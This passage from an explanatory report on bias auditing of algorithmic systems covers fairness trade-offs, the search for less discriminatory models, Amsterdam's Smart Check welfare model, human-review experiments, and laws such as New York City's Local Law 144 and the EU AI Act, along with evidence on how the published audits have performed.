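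where λ is a number the developers choose. Suppose one model is wrong about 8 percent of borrowers and has a gap of 20 points, and another is wrong about 9 percent and has a gap of 8 points. With λ at 0.05, the first has the lower total (0.090 against 0.094). With λ at 0.2, the second does (0.106 against 0.120). Choosing λ means deciding how many extra errors a smaller gap is worth, so an auditor should ask who chose it and why.

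Changing a cut-off takes less work than retraining the model, but the bank would lose about $200 on average for each extra applicant it approved with a score of 0.12. If the model overstates a group's risk, the bank would lose less, or perhaps nothing, but it should then correct the scores.

### Why deleting a protected attribute often fails

Many organisations respond to a finding of bias by deleting race or sex from the model's inputs. This stops the model from using the attribute directly, but other features may reveal much the same information.

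Deleting a variable such as sex can even create a bias. Suppose that among applicants with a gap in their employment, 20 percent of men default but only 4 percent of women, because most of the women were on maternity leave. If there are equal numbers of men and women, a model that cannot see sex gives them all a default risk of about 12 percent. A bank that refuses applicants with a risk above 10 percent would then refuse all of these women, although only 4 percent of them default. Recording the reason for the gap would solve the problem without using sex.

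Deleting protected attributes can also reduce accuracy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, built lending and hiring models for an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first tried reweighting the data, but could not satisfactorily protect both gender and nationality at once, so they removed both attributes. The lending model's accuracy then fell from 91.7 to 84.5 percent.

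If an organisation removes a sensitive attribute from a model's inputs, it should still keep that attribute in a separate file that only the testers can open. Without this record, the auditor could not detect disparities between groups.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is making decisions about people based on a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is causing adverse impact without enough business need. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a firm that justifies a practice with adverse impact can still lose its case if the plaintiff points to an alternative that would serve the firm's goals equally well with less disparate impact.

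Training involves chance, so two equally accurate models can disagree about particular applicants, and alternatives to a biased model often exist. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and Kim (2024) argue that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model "almost always exists", and that a firm can hardly call its own model necessary if it could have found a better one with reasonable effort. Their argument is a good reason to search, but it does not establish how much searching will reduce discrimination.

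Critics object that a firm could search forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. A firm may stop when

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ *c*/*b*

where *c* is the cost of training a model and *b* is the value the firm puts on reducing the gap by one unit. If training costs $200 and the bank values each percentage point at $10,000, it can stop when another model would reduce the gap by no more than 0.02 points on average. The bank cannot know this average, so the method calculates an upper limit from the models trained so far. The bank could show the calculation to a court, though a bank that put a low value on fairness could justify a very short search.

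On public credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases became tiny after fewer than ten. These results come from repeated runs of one training procedure. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes also comparing different types of model, using mortgage lending as its example. With either search, the chosen model's small gap is probably due in part to luck, so the auditor should measure the gap again on records the bank did not use in the search.

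Banks have done this kind of work for longer than most organisations. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most of those who described a search said they removed one feature at a time and retrained, a method that can miss correlated features. A few trained thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest one that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the original. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists two looser standards. An alternative may count as equally effective if it falls within the original's margin of error, or if it still outperforms an earlier version of the bank's system.

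Some developers accept no loss of performance. One interviewee complained that these developers would reject an alternative scoring 0.49 on a performance measure because the original scored 0.5, even though banks let models deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining them. The comparison is a good argument against the claim that any loss is unacceptable. However, a bank may tolerate deterioration because retraining is expensive rather than because the loss is harmless.

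### The legal objection to using group data

Reducing a disparity usually requires knowing or estimating which group each person belongs to. If a firm then treats groups differently to equalise their results, it faces the legal objection that this is disparate treatment. The objection applies most clearly when a firm sets a separate cut-off for each race.

The objection to treating applicants differently by race is weaker when a bank searches for a better model, because the bank would apply the chosen model to everyone in the same way and no applicant's score would depend on her own race. Race would still influence the choice of model, and some people would lose loans they would have received under the original one. But no applicant has a right to the first model a bank happens to train, and an equally accurate alternative identifies reliable borrowers just as well.

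Many of the lenders interviewed took the cautious view and kept data on race from their model developers. A separate team tested for disparities. In some firms, that team could tell developers to change a model but could not show them the results, so the developers had to guess what was wrong. Another firm gave developers an automatic estimate of bias but limited how often they could run it, because 150 runs might indirectly reveal the group data.

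Black and colleagues found that lenders did this work mainly because they expected regulators to examine them. That pressure has weakened. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main lending regulation, effective 21 July 2026, although Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the Bureau's interpretation. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations challenged the change in court that October.

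### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried several of these remedies on Smart Check, a model for checking welfare applications. Caseworkers read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases and avoid bias. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

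The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, which investigated with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this arrangement required trust and that the city could not reproduce some of its earlier figures.

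Smart Check was an interpretable model with 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. This was a poor sample because investigators judged that more than half of those cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they screened. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

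According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the system, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council's comments persuaded the designers to use fewer features and drop age. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

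In 2022, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and experts checked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
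| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The measure in the last row gives the opposite result, because the measures conflict when groups differ in how often they need investigation.

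The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

To repair the model, the designers reweighted its training data by nationality. In a standard version of this method, each record gets the weight

number of such records expected if group and label were unrelated / actual number

Suppose the data contain 500 Western applicants, of whom 200 deserved investigation, and 500 non-Western applicants, of whom 300 did. If nationality were unrelated to deserving investigation, each group would have 250 such cases. The 200 Western cases get a weight of 1.25 and the 300 non-Western cases a weight of 0.83. Among the applicants who did not deserve investigation, the Western cases get 0.83 and the non-Western cases 1.25. In the weighted data, half of each group deserves investigation. The weighting corrects the records if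 past investigators were too hard on non-Western applicants, but if the original difference was real, it teaches the model something false.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it also appeared 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

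The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, mostly in the summer of 2023. It had promised in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for citizens. Smart Check increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men.

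A likely explanation for the extra investigations is that a model trained on data in which most cases deserve investigation will tend to overestimate the need for it among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 18 percent of 800 men and 22 percent of 800 women, the difference would be barely significant (*z* of about 2).

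The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison of bias impossible.

The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he could not have justified using a heavily biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

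### Did fair design fail, or did testing work?

De Zwart thinks Smart Check shows that a city can follow all the usual advice on responsible AI and still build something it should not use. He objects to judging people by what others did in the past, a problem that reweighting cannot fix. The Participation Council had also predicted a discriminatory result. On this reading, the city asked how to make profiling fair before deciding whether to profile applicants at all.

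A defender can reply that the tests served their purpose. The city found a bias, tried to fix it, found that the fix had failed and stopped within months. DUO, by contrast, used its untested profile for more than a decade.

The evidence for the second reading is stronger, although some applicants did face needless investigations during the pilot. One project with unrepresentative data and subjective labels is not enough to show that fair design is impossible, but it does show that a repair can look successful and then fail on new cases. The city could have reduced the harm by first running the reweighted model on new applications without acting on its results, and adjusting the cut-off.

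Ending the project did not remove bias from Amsterdam's decisions either, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch applicants. It promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. An organisation that withdraws a system should test whatever replaces it just as carefully.

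### Human review as a safeguard

Organisations often keep a biased system and have a person review its recommendations. The Joint Research Centre's experiment tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to do timed sums and to decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as an employee or borrower, and earned more if the person they chose performed well.

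The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One had no AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that professionals were no more likely to follow a fair AI model than a generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

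Participants did not follow either model blindly. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Their overrides partly reflected their own preferences for a gender or nationality. Human review therefore lost some of the models' accuracy without preventing discrimination. In later interviews, 13 participants tended to put their employer's interests above their own idea of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the models.

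A University of Washington experiment found that people followed AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five CVs for interview within four minutes. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and participants who rejected that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers analysed 1,526 of these choices across 16 occupations.

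For high-status jobs, participants picked more White candidates 49.3 percent of the time without AI. This rose to 90.4 percent when the AI recommended only White candidates. When it recommended only the other group, participants favoured that group 90.7 percent of the time. When the AI's bias was more moderate, the researchers found no significant difference between its choices and the participants'. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor quality changed their choices in some conditions.

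The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that people may recognise AI bias without being able to resist it fully. The experiment supports equally well the simpler explanation that participants could follow the AI without choosing anyone worse, since the candidates were about equally good, and saw too few recommendations to notice a pattern. Most participants were also not experienced recruiters. The 90 percent figure therefore does not show how often a professional would accept a plainly worse candidate, but many real shortlists do contain candidates who are hard to rank.

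Before choosing between job candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between race and status. The researchers report that taking the test made people up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. None of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is weak support for bias training.

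A reviewer who sees one application at a time can't easily detect a bias that appears only across hundreds, so organisations can give that task to someone who sees all the final decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the joint results of people and AI, letting reviewers explain their overrides, and giving them feedback on their performance. An auditor should test the decisions people make with the AI and compare them with those made by the AI alone and by people alone.

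### Recording and accepting the remaining risk

Few remedies remove a disparity completely, so someone has to decide whether the organisation can tolerate what remains. At the lenders that Black and colleagues studied, this was a business decision. A fair-lending team could recommend a less discriminatory model, but an executive could reject it as too expensive and accept the legal risk.

The auditor should not accept the risk herself, because she would later have to judge her own decision. Her job is to make sure that a named person with authority over the system accepts it in writing, after seeing the alternatives. The bank's record might look like this:

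| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | The bank approves 69 percent of group A and 63 percent of group B; the plausible range for the gap is about 2 to 10 points |
| Cause | A change of feature explained 14 of the original 20 points; nobody has explained the remaining 6 |
| Remedies considered | The bank restored the old feature; it rejected a model with a 3-point gap because of an estimated cost of $40,000 a year |
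| Who may be harmed | Reliable borrowers in group B |
| Who accepted the risk | The head of lending, with the date and reasons |
| Safeguard | A second loan officer reviews refusals close to the cut-off |
| Next test | In six months, or sooner if the monthly gap exceeds 10 points |

The record shows the board that the bank could have halved the gap for $40,000 and chose not to. That record matters because the head of lending accepts a risk that falls mostly on other people. If the auditor thinks the risk is too serious for one manager to accept, she should take it to the board. The bank can also consult the people affected, but the example of Amsterdam's Participation Council shows that consultation does not give them the power to refuse.

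The acceptance should expire on a fixed date, so a temporary compromise does not become permanent. The bank should also test again when it starts lending to a new population and after any change to the model, its data, the cut-off or the staff's instructions. A limit on the monthly gap can catch changes that nobody announced, but it must allow for chance. With 1,000 applicants from each group each month and a true gap of 6 points, the measured gap would exceed a 10-point limit by chance about once in three years. It would exceed a 7-point limit about every third month, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warning.

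## What audits do laws and professional standards require, and what have they achieved?

The bank in the loan example keeps its record of remaining risk by choice. Few laws require organisations to audit AI systems for bias. As of December 2026, the main exception is a New York City law on hiring tools. The European Union has adopted broader requirements, but those for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Most other laws forbid discriminatory results and leave companies to decide how to look for them.

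| Law | Does it require a bias audit? | Must the company publish the results? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, every year, by an independent auditor | A summary | Nothing under this law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider must examine its data for bias, and usually assesses its own system | No | The provider must take measures against the bias |
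| Illinois employment law | No | No | The employer may be liable for discrimination |
| California employment rules | No, but testing can count as evidence | No | The employer may be liable for discrimination |

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may not use such a tool for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

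New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways this can happen: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people had reached. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one of several equally weighted factors can therefore decide that the law does not apply, and outsiders have no easy way to check.

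DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guidance, sets out the calculations. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If it scores them, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios, and may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

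The median is a poor substitute for the cutoff an employer actually uses, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups, and 52 from group A and 48 from group B score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 from group A and 5 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. The law does not require anyone to calculate this second ratio.

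The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the rates and the ratios. It must also give the date it began using the tool and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. An employer that skips the audit faces penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper.

Local Law 144 sets no standard that audit results must meet, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. DCWP reminds employers that other laws forbid discrimination, and it refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. In auditors' strict sense, a finding is a failure to meet a standard, so these audits contain no findings about bias. Supporters of the law can reply that disclosure is useful without a threshold, because a rejected applicant who sees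 a ratio of 0.3 has a reason to consult a lawyer.

Employers must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that they will use a tool. DLA Piper describes this requirement as including a right to opt out. DCWP's guidance is narrower and requires the notice to explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring as high-risk, so the bank's loan model would need to comply if the bank lent in Europe. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. A bank that builds its own model is both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

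The Act's rules on data address design decisions more directly than New York's law does. A provider has to record its design choices and its assumptions about what the data measure. An auditor could use that record to ask why a hospital score treats cost as a measure of need. The provider must also use data that represent the relevant people well enough for the system's purpose. It must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures to prevent or reduce them.

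The technical documentation must show that the system complies, and must cover the system's intended purpose, the reasons for the main design choices and what the system optimises for. Without this record, an auditor has to reconstruct those facts from old emails and interviews. The system must also keep logs. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

The Act mostly requires transparency towards the deployer. The provider's instructions must include the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A rejected borrower has no right to see this information. The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, and override or stop it. The experiment at the Commission's research centre showed that being able to override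 a system does not guarantee effective oversight.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, check their own compliance. This is closer to a first-party audit than an independent one. The Act sets no maximum disparity between groups and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards.

Those standards are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites their delay and slow progress in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The duties for stand-alone systems now begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, they begin on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review warns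 companies that this is not a general pause, since many other parts of the Act kept their original dates. Europe's data protection and equality laws also already apply to these systems.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

European data protection law forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. A company that wanted to know whether its model treated ethnic minorities fairly could therefore lack both the data and a clear right to collect them.

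The original Act gave an exception only to providers of high-risk systems. The final text of the amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The exception already applies, so a provider can begin testing before its other duties take effect. Companies outside the high-risk rules may use the exception but do not have to look for bias.

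In January 2026, while the amendment was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the test of strict necessity, the National Law Review reports. The final text keeps it. A company must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also control and document who sees the sensitive data, and record why it needed that data.

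Some of these safeguards will make auditing harder. The company must not share the data with other parties or let them access it. On a strict reading, an outside auditor could not look at the records and would have to write a test for the company's staff to run, as journalists did in Amsterdam. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Deletion protects the people in the records, but a correction can fail on new applicants, as Amsterdam's did. To detect such a failure, a company that had deleted its data would need to collect new data and justify collecting it again.

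### State and federal law in the United States

No US state has copied New York City's requirement for annual audits of hiring tools in general. Since January 2026, Illinois has instead prohibited employers from using AI in hiring or promotion if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for one. Employers must also tell people that they are using AI. They do not have to test for bias, but a court can hold them responsible for discrimination that a test would have found.

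California has given employers a stronger incentive to test their systems for bias. Under state rules in force since October 2025, a court may consider whether an employer did so, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the related records for four years. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions, such as hiring, to notify people and in many cases let them opt out.

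Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI went furthest on paper. Among other things, it required reasonable care to avoid discrimination and yearly impact assessments by organisations using the systems. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and businesses and the federal government continued to oppose it. The 2024 wording may therefore no longer describe employers' duties.

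Federal policy has moved the other way since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Agencies then withdrew or challenged several of the rules that support such cases, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's lending regulation and the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue even if no agency will bring a case for them.

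The federal government also uses "bias" in a different sense. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under that order, a model is biased if its developer has made it distort its answers to favour a set of political beliefs, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. An auditor applying these principles would check whether a model's answers were accurate and even-handed, whereas an auditor in New York compares results for different groups of applicants. A model could pass either test and fail the other. For example, a model that gives politically slanted answers might still rank CVs without regard to race.

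The two ideas of bias can also conflict. In December 2025, another executive order criticised Colorado's law on the ground that it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes. That can happen if a developer trains a model to ignore a real difference between groups in the records. Not every correction has this effect. Changing the hospital score's target from cost to illness, for example, reduced the disparity and brought the score closer to its purpose.

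### Professional standards

When the law doesn't specify an audit method, an auditor can use published standards. Three of the best known are ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), IEEE 7003 (an engineering standard on algorithmic bias), and the AI accountability framework of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. All three include checks on both how an organisation manages AI and the system itself, but in very different proportions.

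| Standard | Checks on management | Checks on the system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Policy, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers | The organisation must plan and document its own tests; the standard sets no measure of bias and no limit |
| IEEE 7003 (2024) | Whether the organisation has identified the people affected and kept a "bias profile", a running record of its decisions about bias | Whether the data represent those people, and whether results differ between them at launch and later |
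| GAO framework (2021) | Goals, roles, staff skills and risk management | Reliability of the data, performance against the stated goals, possible bias, and changes over time |

An organisation can pay an accredited body to certify it against ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has procedures and follows them, but it does not certify any particular model. Two banks could both hold one even if the first bank's loan model has an impact ratio of 0.95 and the second's has 0.60, provided that the second bank assessed the risk and its managers accepted it.

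The GAO's framework is the most useful of the three for auditors testing a system's results against its purpose. It pairs its questions with audit procedures and calls for performance measures that follow from the system's goals. But like the Institute of Internal Auditors' framework, it leaves the auditor to choose the groups and decide how large a gap matters. IEEE 7003 gives more guidance on finding the affected groups, but it also leaves the organisation to set and justify its own limits.

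Checks on management are still useful because a working procedure may catch future mistakes, whereas a test of results covers only one version of a system on one set of data. But an audit that checks only procedures would miss a bad target that staff had carefully documented.

### What 116 New York audits contained

New York's law has produced the largest public collection of legally required bias audits. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They counted 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 employers and software vendors. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger rules, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

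Finding the audits took six people hundreds of hours. The city keeps no public register, and employers had put the reports on careers pages, in privacy policies and in individual job adverts. The researchers searched the websites of employers and auditors, compared lists with other teams and used audits they had found to look for others by the same firm. Some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the team began saving permanent copies. One report disappeared before the researchers had checked their figures.

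They found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The gap does not show how many companies broke the law, because much of this software may fall outside the law's definition, and some of the companies may hire nobody in New York. Wright and colleagues (2024) had already encountered this problem in *Null Compliance*, which found just 13 distinct reports. They used the term "null compliance" for situations where employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or has read the definition narrowly.

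About three-quarters of the 44 reports used historical data from real applicants. Another 16 percent used test data, which the law permits when there are too few real records, and the researchers could not identify the source in the rest. The city has set no requirements for test data, and in some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit provides no information about the tool, because random scores will be roughly equal across groups however the tool treats real people.

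Historical data had problems too. An employer may rely on data pooled from many companies, even for dissimilar jobs, if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. The researchers also found identical results in reports from different employers. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that probably contained some of the same analyses. The study of pymetrics showed that pooling can hide a disparity that affects many individual positions.

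In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and none of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had found that 96 percent of 386 individual ratios were above 0.8. The two figures can be reconciled because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit reports 20 of them and each has an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one will. The 53 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that half of the tools discriminate. Many of the low ratios may come from small groups. The researchers saw a clear pattern in only 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, where a non-White group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants.

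A correctly calculated impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for comparison.

### How missing data could change the results

In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. In several, the people missing this information far outnumbered the rest. DCWP does not allow auditors to estimate it from names or addresses, which prevents estimation errors but leaves the data missing.

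Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each result. If *x* applicants have not stated their race, and all of them might belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

selected / (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

where "selected" and "applied" count only the people known to belong to the group. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, another 50 applicants have not stated their race, and the most selected group has a rate of 55 percent. The published impact ratio is 0.91. If all the unknown applicants are Black, their group's rate could be anywhere from 33 to 67 percent, and the ratio anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21.

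On this calculation, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent. Both figures show how many of the published results are too incomplete to rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, and neither estimates how many tools break it.

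Auditors could narrow the range because they normally know whether the tool selected each applicant, even if they do not know that person's race. If the tool selected 25 of the 50 unknown applicants in the example, the Black selection rate must be between 50/125 (if only the 25 rejected people are Black) and 75/125 (if only the 25 selected people are Black). With the comparison rate unchanged, the ratio is between 0.73 and 1.09. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish results for people of unknown race, but the city requires only a count of them.

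### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

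The 17 violations were only potential, and one company could account for several, so the count does not establish that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample also cannot be used to estimate compliance across the city, because DCWP drew it from researchers' and campaigners' lists of employers with published audits, which left out every employer that had published nothing. The comparison is much better evidence about the city's reviewers, since both teams examined the same material and reached very different counts.

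DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. An applicant who never learns that a tool scored her has no reason to complain, and applicants who did try could have trouble getting through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 percent never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better reviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Without that process, employers that have published nothing are the least likely to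 attract attention.

A more active approach may be coming. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes a department with a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. His early priorities include algorithmic decisions, prices and subscriptions. WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Like DLA Piper, the firm has a commercial interest in clients taking the risk seriously, which is a reason for some caution about its forecast.

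### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

New York requires that an auditor not work for the employer or vendor, not have helped develop or distribute the tool, and not have a material financial interest in either company. It does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. A vendor may hire the auditor and pass the report to its customers. An auditor can therefore qualify as independent and still rely on future work from the company they are auditing.

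In its published audits, one auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, even when race or sex data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients with bad results may have fixed the tool before publishing an audit, dropped it, or decided that the law did not cover them. Readers cannot tell from the published reports alone which of these happened.

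Limited access is another weakness. In interviews with other researchers about Local Law 144, auditors described serious difficulty getting the data they needed. The law does not give them a right to any particular access, and most reports do not state what the auditor could see. An auditor's independence adds little if the auditor can see only a table of totals from the vendor.

Financial auditing offers partial remedies, such as licensing, public rules for reaching a verdict and limits on shopping around for a favourable opinion. Gerchick and colleagues mention all of these, and also propose that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool. The university that audited pymetrics added another safeguard by collecting its grant before delivering its findings. These measures would help little if the law still required the wrong calculation. Even an independent auditor would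 be giving applicants an accurate rate of scores above the median, which few employers' decisions depend on.

### Does publication make companies improve?

The best evidence that it can is from audits of facial analysis products, done several years before New York's law. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, and named the companies when they published the results. The products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

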